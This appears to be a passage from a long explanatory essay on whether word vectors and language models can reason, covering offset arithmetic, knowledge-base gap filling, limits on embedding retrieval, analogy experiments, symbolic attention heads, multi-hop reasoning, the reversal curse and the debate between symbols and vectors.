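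Even a good offset predicts people's answers poorly. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used 846 analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. With GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, the top result from offset arithmetic matched a human answer only 4.8% of the time. Ranking words by their similarity to the analogy's third word predicted the full range of human answers better than offset arithmetic did.

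However, when Liu and colleagues asked people to rate completed analogies, the ones that fitted the offset more closely tended to get higher ratings. The offset therefore captures part of what makes an analogy good, even if people do not use it to find one. The study also found little sign that language models use the offset. On average, the models wrote better analogies than people did, but offsets in their internal vectors predicted the ratings much less well than offsets in GloVe did.

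### Filling gaps in a knowledge base

Offset arithmetic is more useful when a program also has explicit facts. Displacer, the system that Summers-Stay and colleagues built in 2016, combined word2vec with a version of Cyc. Cyc could not name the capital of Germany, because its builders had entered their facts before reunification. Displacer found countries with vectors close to Germany's, looked up their capitals in Cyc, and calculated an estimate from each one:

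estimated capital = Paris − France + Germany

It then averaged the estimates and returned the nearest word, which was "Berlin".

The researchers tested this by hiding each known answer in turn. Displacer's first guess was right for 30% of capitals, 25% of currencies and 78% of the places that sports teams represent, but only 5% of the sounds that animals make. Displacer cannot identify in advance which guesses are right, so they are useful only as suggestions for a person to check.

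A test on machine parts shows how much the offset helps. Cyc recognised 199 of 346 machines, and adding word vectors raised this to 294. When the program borrowed parts from similar machines, 39% of its top three answers were correct. This rose to 60% when it also shifted each part's vector by the offset, the difference between the two machines' vectors. For a backhoe (a type of digger), the suggestions included a bucket and a clutch, but also, wrongly, a submarine sandwich.

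Explicit facts also helped with analogies. On questions about currencies, word2vec alone scored 35%, Cyc alone 52%, and the two together 70%. On 374 harder analogies from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the vectors alone scored 12%, Cyc alone 0%, and the combined system 24%. Most of that gain came from rejecting answers that were the wrong part of speech or variants of the input words.

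### Why adding displacements is not a proof

Summers-Stay (2018) wanted to go further and carry out chains of deduction with vectors, so that a machine could foresee accidents. Suppose it has two facts, that a finger is on a cutting board and that people use a cutting board with a knife. A rule says that if X is located at Y, and Y is used with Z, then X could be affected by Z. With vectors, the program can combine the facts by adding their displacements:

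(cutting board − finger) + (knife − cutting board) = knife − finger

The cutting board cancels out, leaving a vector that goes directly from finger to knife. A knowledge base might have to search many paths to find this connection.

The difficulty is that the cancellation works for any word in the middle:

(teapot − finger) + (knife − teapot) = knife − finger

The displacement between any two words always equals a sum of other displacements, even if the words are unrelated, so we can't learn anything about fingers and knives from the arithmetic alone.

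Summers-Stay (2017) avoided this by allowing only displacements that come from stored facts. To test whether finger leads to knife, the program looks for a few stored facts whose displacements add up to knife − finger. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) describes the same test and suggests that it makes a knowledge base less brittle.

The program has to penalise solutions that use many facts, because if the vectors have 300 numbers, any 300 facts whose displacements point in independent directions can produce any displacement exactly, given suitable weights. Even a sum of few facts proves a relation only if the facts are true, they join end to end, and a rule allows their relations to be chained. Either of the last two conditions can fail.

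The facts needed for a chain of reasoning do not always share a term. Summers-Stay gives the example of linking Michael Jackson to music through "Michael Jackson is a songwriter" and "a musician composes music". The program joins these facts although "songwriter" and "musician" are not the same, so the link is a guess based on similarity. Such guesses are often helpful. For example, linking "bears eat grubs" to "insects live in dead trees" helps explain why a bear is digging in a dead tree.

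Chaining relations is riskier, because the 2017 method ignores what each relation is and treats every fact as "this leads to that". Suppose the facts include that *The Office* uses irony and that irony is typical of British humour. Adding them leads from *The Office* to British humour, which happens to be right. But if the facts also include that the American sitcom *Seinfeld* uses irony, the same step wrongly leads from *Seinfeld* to British humour.

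The sums can also mix up who goes with whom. If Tom teases Priya and Sam teases Ann, the total is:

(Priya − Tom) + (Ann − Sam) = (Ann − Tom) + (Priya − Sam)

The total is the same as if Tom had teased Ann and Sam had teased Priya. This is another form of the binding problem, and Summers-Stay points out that it makes some combinations of facts impossible to recover except by chance.

In a test with 906,000 facts from Cyc and ConceptNet, the method always found a path between concepts one step apart, but succeeded only 65% of the time for two steps and 37% for three. All the test pairs had a real path between them, so the experiment does not show how often the method would connect unrelated concepts.

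The program did better at a simpler task, finding the colours of apples. It subtracted "apple" from the sum of six colour words and looked for matching facts. It gave red a weight of 1.00, green 0.99 and yellow 0.72. The next match, a fact about cordon bleu and the colour blue, had a weight of only 0.08. But the knowledge base already contained the three correct facts, so the vectors helped to find them without inferring anything new.

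Even when the chain is valid, the stored facts and the rule prove the conclusion, and the vectors help find the chain quickly. Summers-Stay acknowledges that adding displacements works well only for one-to-one relations, such as that between a cow and its moo, so it cannot represent which shops sell which products.

### Blueberries and blue jays

Summers-Stay also gives an analogy that most people would find easy: blueberry is to blue jay as strawberry is to what? The answer is cardinal, a red bird. Word2vec's first answer was "blue jays", followed by red-bellied woodpecker, grackle and ovenbird. Its list also included raccoon but not cardinal.

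The vectors had grouped fruits together and birds together, but not red things. Summers-Stay explains that word2vec learned from newspaper articles, which rarely mention the colours of fruit and birds. Strawberries, cardinals and fire engines seldom appear in similar contexts in the news. In the first answer, the rule barring the input words excluded "blue jay" but allowed its plural.

Better sources might fix this failure. Summers-Stay suggests that books for toddlers would mention colours more often, and that vectors learned from images could represent them directly. The underlying problem is that writers leave out what they expect readers to know, which is what led Lenat to start Cyc. People who share a sense of humour rarely explain why a remark is funny, so text may also leave out some of what matters most about British humour.

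### Searches that require reasoning

General text-embedding models, which search engines use to compare queries with documents, are newer and far more capable than word2vec. *QReason* (2026) describes BRIGHT as a test of searching beyond shared words and surface similarity. BRIGHT has 1,384 real queries on subjects such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding.

For many of the questions, people collected the correct passages by following links in good answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains that they then added decoys by searching Google for pages on the same topic that did not answer the question. So choosing the page with the most similar topic is not enough. In other tasks, the goal is to find a solved problem that uses the same theorem, or a programming problem that needs the same method.

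BRIGHT's usual score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If only one document is relevant, ranking it first scores 100 and ranking it third scores 50. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *SmallReason-ColBERT*, give these averages for searches that use one vector per passage, along with a method that only matches words:

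| Model | Type | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words, with no embedding | 14.53 |
| BGE | General embedding model | 13.71 |
| E5-Mistral | General embedding model | 17.93 |
| GritLM | General embedding model | 20.95 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | General embedding model | 22.51 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Trained for searches that need reasoning | 24.38 |

BGE did slightly worse than BM25, which matches words, but the larger general models did clearly better. Qwen3-Embedding did particularly well at finding theorems, scoring 32.9 to BM25's 4.9. This is some evidence for premise 5, since a problem and the theorem that solves it may have few words in common. However, the model may have learned from its training text which theorems go with which kinds of problem, which would be association rather than inference.

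Training for reasoning helps modestly. ReasonIR-8B beat Qwen3-Embedding on nine of the twelve tasks and lost on biology, earth science and finding theorems. The two models differ in other ways, so it is more informative to compare one model before and after training. Abdallah and colleagues raised a small model's score from 18.16 to 21.41 by training it on reasoning-heavy searches and changing some of its design. When they tested a larger model before and after similar training under the same conditions, it had gained only about a quarter of a point.

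An embedding model also has less opportunity to reason than these tests might suggest. It computes the question's vector without access to the documents, so it cannot compare the question with a possible answer in detail. Any inference about which theorem is needed must already be in the question's vector. Search systems can add a language model that processes the question and each document together, but then the language model does the reasoning.

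Search by vectors can miss meaning that a text conveys through irony. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) tests searches for properties that a text implies without stating. One task is to find tweets that take a certain position on a conflict, which their writers may express ironically. Abdallah and colleagues report that a version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 3.2 out of 100 on this task, and their own reasoning-trained model scored 0.03. Even when GPT-5.2 rewrote the queries first, the score was only 6.6. Yet *OBLIQ-Bench* finds that language models can often recognise a match when they read the query and the document together.

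Specialised training can reduce this gap. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a model that still uses one vector per text but learned from searches of this kind. Adding training based on another model's judgements raised its score for finding passages in the same writing style from 9.6 to 21.1, but more of this training made its results on other tasks worse. A single vector can evidently hold more information about style than ordinary training puts there.

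### The limits of a single vector

Some searches are impossible with one vector per document, however good the training. Suppose a search engine holds four jokes, A, B, C and D, and users may want any two of them. If each vector has two numbers and the engine uses cosine similarity, only the direction of each vector matters, so the jokes are points on a circle. The two jokes nearest to a query are always next to each other on the circle. If the jokes are in the order A, B, C, D, no query can return A and C together, or B and D. With a third number, a query can return any pair, because the jokes can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, with a query midway between any two of them.

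Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version of this limit. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there is a query that scores each of them at least 2γ higher than any document outside the set. If the vectors have length 1 and d numbers each, then:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such queries fit into a space with d dimensions. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, vectors need at least 425 dimensions to return every possible set of 100 documents, and at least 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

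Real models probably need many more numbers per vector than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues tested the most favourable case possible by adjusting the vectors directly, without using language, until they gave the right answers. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, the theorem requires at least 4 numbers, but the vectors in this experiment needed more than 18.

The proof requires a clear gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, and the limit weakens as the gap shrinks. Practical systems need some gap, because rounding and noise can easily reverse the order of documents with almost equal scores. The proof also assumes that users might want every possible set of documents, but most sets have nothing in common that anyone would search for.

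Queries with "and", "or" and "not" can still pick out a huge variety of sets of documents. Weller and colleagues mention a test with queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". It has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets, but only 3,357 queries. Models can therefore do well on ordinary tests without coming close to handling all the searches people might make.

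Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to check this with very simple language. The documents state what people like, such as "Jon likes apples", and the queries ask who likes a particular thing. Every combination of two relevant documents has its own query. The best embedding models did badly, even though the queries need no inference.

This limit probably does not explain the low scores on BRIGHT. BRIGHT has few queries, so it needs few combinations. The theorem also does not cover models that keep a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, and those models did not beat ReasonIR-8B on BRIGHT. They were much smaller than ReasonIR-8B, though, so the comparison is not conclusive.

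For national humour, the limit matters most when a search combines several conditions, such as "British sitcoms from the 1970s that use irony but are not satire". One vector has to represent the whole request, including the "not". A database that stores the nation, period, audience and comic devices of each sitcom can check each condition separately, but someone must first decide which sitcoms count as ironic.

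## Reasoning in language models trained only to predict text

Premise 5, that learned vectors support reasoning nobody trained them for, is most plausible for base models, which write their own answers. But it is hard to test on base models, because most published experiments use models that had further training.

### Analogies that nobody taught

The best-known evidence comes from Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022, journal version 2023). They compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on several kinds of analogy. They invented one kind, the digit matrix, so GPT-3 could not have seen it in its training text. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6.

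GPT-3 beat the average of the 40 students, though one student solved every problem. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times the students' odds, so on problems that students got right 60% of the time, GPT-3 would be right about 74% of the time. The types of problem that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3.

Letter strings gave a similar result. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" becomes "i j k m". GPT-3 did better than 57 students on these problems, and its accuracy across problem types correlated with theirs at 0.7. It also scored above the estimated average for high-school students on SAT analogies, which word vectors had mostly failed to solve. Students were clearly better than GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories had the same pattern of cause and effect as a third.

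Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a classic puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage the healthy tissue around it. GPT-3 did not find the intended solution of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. It found this solution after reading a story about a general who sends small groups of soldiers to a fortress along several roads. When asked how to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach, GPT-3 correctly matched the parts of a helpful story to the parts of the problem but proposed plans that made no mechanical sense.

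Nobody had trained GPT-3 on these problems, but the tested version was not a base model, because it had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Earlier versions also did well on some of the tasks, so this further training cannot fully explain the results. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights are public, and confirmed the result for digit matrices.

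### Scrambled alphabets

Alphabetical order is very common in text, so a model might solve letter-string problems through familiarity rather than by finding a rule. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet and widening the gaps between letters. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six problem types, while people did much better.

In a larger test, Lewis and Mitchell (2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet beside each problem. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 solved 48.8% and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. As the alphabet became less familiar, people's accuracy hardly changed, but the models did worse. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large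 Language Models* (2025) reports the same decline in Meta's Llama-3.1 70B.

When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 about the order of letters in the new alphabets, it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. But it often failed to use that order in an analogy.

They also altered the digit matrices and the stories:

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
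| Digit matrix, blank in the last cell | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrix, blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Matrix with symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Story, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Story, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, which is hard to explain if it was only recalling familiar sequences of digits. But moving the blank lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points and did not lower people's at all. The story results are weaker evidence because there were only 18 stories.

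People also struggled when the letter-string problems had one added complication, such as a reversed or longer string to transform, solving only 35.8% of them, while GPT-4 solved 27.1%. Mitchell's objection is mainly about reliability. In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, Mitchell describes the core of understanding as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation".

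### Reasoning or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. They used a shuffled alphabet that begins with x y l k w.

Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that n follows t and s follows c. If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" becomes "p d i s". GPT-4 solved only 21.7% of such problems, but it did about as well as people when it could write and run code. The version that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions.

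The code replaced each letter with its position in the alphabet, which nobody had told GPT-4 to do. The example above becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and 21 22 23 24 → 21 22 23 25. Without code, GPT-4 gave the correct distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, which supports the view that counting was the obstacle. Its mistakes also resembled people's, since 38% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's.

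Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that t is the ninth letter, only that n comes after it. They also point out that the code helped less with sorting a string or repairing a faulty one, where position numbers are less useful.

The code result shows that GPT-4 could find the rule, because it used code only to convert the letters and worked out the rest itself. But it found the rule only after turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve hard problems this way. They do, but the people in these experiments did not need to, and the dispute is about why GPT-4 needed to.

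Later models have largely overtaken the original criticism. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each with the scrambled alphabet:

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
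| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people solved 51.5% of the problems that used every second letter. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. The models' failures were concentrated in particular tasks. On problems that used every second letter, Qwen repaired only 3% of faulty sequences and GLM only 7%, although Qwen's overall score was above the human figure.

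The table does not prove premise 5, for two reasons. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet that had been public since 2023, so the models may have seen it, or even the problems, during training. More importantly, GPT-3 had much less further training than these models.

### Symbol-like steps inside the network

Scores alone cannot show how a model reaches its answers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside 13 open models as they completed sequences of arbitrary word fragments. A typical problem was:

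- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The rule is that the third item repeats the first (ABA), so the answer is "ks". In other problems, the third item repeats the second (ABB). The fragments are random, so a model cannot answer from knowledge of which words go together. Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly 95% of the time after two examples.

Researchers call each of a transformer's parallel sets of attention an attention head. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that work in sequence:

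1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third item of each example with the items before it. They pass on the item's role, A or B, with little information about the item itself.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look back from the end of the problem to the third item of each completed example, and predict which role comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the item that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

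The last step works only if the model has bound role A to "ks". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not do this unless they implemented symbols.

To test whether the heads really do this, the researchers swapped their outputs between problems. They paired "iac, ilege, iac" with "ilege, iac, iac". Both end in "iac", but its role is A in one and B in the other. If a head's output represents the role, moving it from the second problem to the first should push the model from "ks" towards "ixe". They measured the push with:

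s = (f*(ixe) − f*(ks)) − (f(ixe) − f(ks))

Here f is the model's score for a possible next item before the swap, and f* is the score after it. In a made-up example, the score for "ixe" stays at 4 while the score for "ks" falls from 10 to 8.5, so s = (4 − 8.5) − (4 − 10) = 1.5. Only a small share of the heads had a clear effect, and these heads appeared across the layers in the expected order.

Switching off the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. The researchers had to switch off nearly all of the other heads to reduce it as much. A simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two kinds of head was over 98% accurate on fragments that were not in its training data.

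This is strong evidence that the models use something like variables, at least for simple rules. The outputs still carried some information about the particular fragments, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. The same three stages appeared in letter strings and word analogies, but word analogies often involved different heads. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, did badly on the task and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads.

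To find out where such steps come from, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. They then intervened on the vector h at the third item of an ABA example:

h − (average vector for role A) + (average vector for role B)

This is the same offset arithmetic, applied to a role instead of a word. If the network uses the role, its answer should flip to the one that ABB would give. Almost no answers flipped with 200 training examples, but all of them did with 100,000 or more. A larger vocabulary and more rules had similar effects, while changing the network's design made little difference.

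A network could also get the right answers without using the roles. When each training item always had the same role, networks with a small vocabulary scored almost perfectly on familiar problems but failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Accuracy on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rule.

These experiments explain how prediction could produce symbol-like steps, because varied data make a general rule more useful than memorised associations. They are not direct evidence for premise 5, since Li and Webb trained their networks on the same task they tested. It is unclear whether ordinary text is varied enough to have the same effect on language models for harder kinds of reasoning.

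### Questions that need two steps

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a language model has to retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed the song, then the fact that he married Yoko Ono. If it answers immediately, both steps must happen in a single pass through its layers, but if it writes "John Lennon" first, it can use that name in a new pass through all of them.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models made-up facts so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine two facts if they wrote out the steps, but without writing them out they did no better than chance. According to an earlier version of the paper, they did better when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the question.

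A likely reason is that a transformer works through its layers in order. It has to find the first fact in earlier layers before it can look up the second in later ones, so it can't use the second fact if that fact is stored only in the earlier layers. This fits the finding of *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* that transformers seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer such questions directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which models found the middle fact but their later layers often did not use it.

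Success at combining facts also varies greatly with the type of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A general ability to chain facts would not depend so much on what the facts are about.

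*Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides the cleanest test of premise 5, because its models had learned only to predict general text. Each problem gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. When the text stated the year directly, the models were right at least 99.1% of the time. When they had to combine two statements, most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

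Eight billion parameters is small by current standards, and larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-step questions right.

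The ability is therefore growing, but it seems to take a lot of data to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on questions that take two to four steps of reasoning to answer. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. If each extra step multiplied the data by ten, for instance, four steps would need a hundred times as much as two. The number of layers the models needed grew only in proportion to the number of steps.

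An ontology does not have this difficulty, because a program can follow two of its links as easily as one. The practical solution for a language model is to let it write the steps down. Many base models can do this because their training text often includes people's written reasoning.

### Facts that work in one direction

Another limit is what researchers call the reversal curse. A model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" during training may be unable to answer who Bob's wife is, though it can usually answer if the sentence is in its prompt.

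Training a left-to-right language model on "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches it to predict "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", but not "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". Famous facts appear in both orders, so this failure to reverse a fact mostly affects obscure or invented ones. In Wikidata, by contrast, one entry recording that Ray Galton and Alan Simpson wrote *Hancock's Half Hour* lets a user search from the writers to the programme or the reverse.

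A model should not reverse every sentence, because "a spaniel is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a spaniel. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "husband of" and "wife of".

Several remedies partly overcome the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) lists earlier ones, including shuffling parts of sentences, adding reversed examples, and training models to predict in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed facts from almost zero to 50%. They also proved that a single-layer transformer can overcome the problem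 with the same kind of data. This is good evidence that the reversal curse is not a fixed limit of models that read from left to right.

A model can answer both "Who is Alice's husband?" and "Who is Bob's wife?" without storing the marriage as a single fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to predict the missing parts of sentences. Their vectors appeared to store "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as two separate entries, and the models answered both questions only if training had required them to predict both names. An explicit rule covers every married couple at once, while these models apparently had to learn each couple twice.

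The reversal curse is the clearest evidence against a strong version of premise 5. Inferring "B is A" from "A is B" is trivial, but models trained only to predict text often fail to do it, even when they have learned that A is B.

### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning training usually uses mathematics or programming problems because a computer can check the answers. The trained models are far more accurate than their base models on a single try. Researchers disagree about whether the training adds new abilities or draws out ones the base model already had.

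One way to investigate this is to give the base model many tries. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 3% chance of solving each of ten problems, while a reasoning-trained model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. On a single try, the base model averages 3% and the trained one 54%. After 100 tries at each problem, the base model has solved about 95% of the problems at least once, and the trained one only 60%.

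Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared the performance of base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with that of versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when each model had only a few tries at a problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of tries grew. With enough tries, the base models could solve almost every problem that the trained ones could. On this evidence, reasoning training helps models find good solutions more often but doesn't make new ones possible, and it may even rule some out.

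Yue and colleagues read base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning behind nearly all of them. Lucky guesses could still explain some of the models' successes, since many mathematical problems have short answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also brought base models close to reasoning-trained ones without further training. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions to which the model gives a higher probability.

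The main opposing evidence comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. After much longer training, their model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, so the experiment did not compare a base model with a trained one.

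Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three kinds of attention head in three families of models as the models learned from examples in the prompt. The circuit was already working when the models still got most answers wrong. When a model had seen only one example, copying in activations from a prompt with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. This shows that a model can have a mechanism without using it fully, though Wessel did not study reasoning training.

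The distinction between adding an ability and drawing one out is less clear at the extremes. A base model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough tries it would produce a proof of any provable theorem, but that would not show that it can prove them all. A few hundred tries is a fairer test, but somebody still has to pick out the right answer, and choosing good steps reliably is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. The 2025 results support a modest form of premise 5, that a model trained to predict text learns many of the parts of reasoning but uses them unreliably until it is trained further.

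### Test scores in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 do well on tests designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

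That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 30-point difference between the two OpenAI runs shows how much the software around a model can matter. Running code made a similar difference to GPT-4 on scrambled alphabets.

Mitchell's demand for reliability is harder to meet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with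 text. Most of the remaining unreliability in this test therefore comes from reading images rather than drawing conclusions from words.

These results make it hard to argue that neural networks cannot reason about new situations, but they do not settle premise 5, because the models had extensive reasoning training. A fair test would give ARC-AGI-3 to versions of the same models from before that training. Companies rarely release these base versions of their leading models, which would also need examples to show them what to do because they have not been trained to follow instructions.

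## Whether symbols and vectors are rivals

The case for vectors does not imply that they should replace symbols, though people who accept it often conclude this. Vectors could capture British humour better than any hierarchy and still be a poor way to work out which sitcoms began before 1970. Researchers hold four main views on how the two are related. Some think symbols were a mistake. Others think designers must build in the ability to manipulate symbols, while a third group thinks networks can learn it. A fourth group thinks symbols and vectors describe one system at different levels and may already have merged.

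### Were symbols a mistake?

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton gave a talk at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols". The title apparently refers to the aether, a substance that physicists wrongly believed carried light. The same year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton called in Nature for new methods to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites both in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* as signs that the three hoped to get rid of symbols entirely.

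The best argument for vectors is that they help a network generalise. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) accept that people communicate in symbols but argue that a network should convert each symbol into a vector, so that most of what it learns about "Tuesday" also applies to "Thursday". A symbolic program can do this only if somebody has classed both as weekdays and written rules about weekdays.

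Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit symbols, rules or a proof checker. LeCun has also called them "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A rule that returns only true or false usually gives the same answer after such a small change, so the error does not show which way to move the weight.

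Logic tensor networks avoid this by giving each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. If "and" multiplies the values, then 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4. Raising the 0.5 to 0.51 raises the result to 0.408, so training has a direction in which to adjust the values. But the conclusions are then true only to a degree.

In the 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that since the 1950s, systems built on people's insights have repeatedly lost to systems that use more data and computing power. Cyc fits this pattern. If Sutton is right, the advantage of adding symbols should disappear as data and computing power grow.

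The evidence on this is mixed. Scientific American describes work by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao on questions about scenes, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. Mao uses a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about their positions. A network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with 7,000. This large reduction in data doesn't refute Sutton, because the network alone can also reach 99% with enough examples.

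Chess is a harder case for Sutton. Stockfish, the best chess program, still combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, even though computers can play chess against themselves as often as anyone likes. But chess has exact rules, so the success of symbols there is weak evidence about humour.

The three pioneers object to how symbolic AI works, but they want networks to have the abilities it aimed for. In 2021 they wrote that they would like these to include manipulating abstract variables and recombining pieces of knowledge, with networks still computing with vectors.

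### Built in or learned?

Marcus argues that either symbol manipulation or some undiscovered ability that leads to it must be innate. This is weaker than the claim Marcus is known for, that symbol manipulation itself must be innate. In Marcus's laboratory, infants applied abstract patterns to new examples. Marcus also argues that a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient, and that LeCun's own image-recognition networks benefit from it. As further evidence, Marcus pointed out that networks kept failing at the same things. For example, Google's Minerva, then one of the best models at mathematics, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

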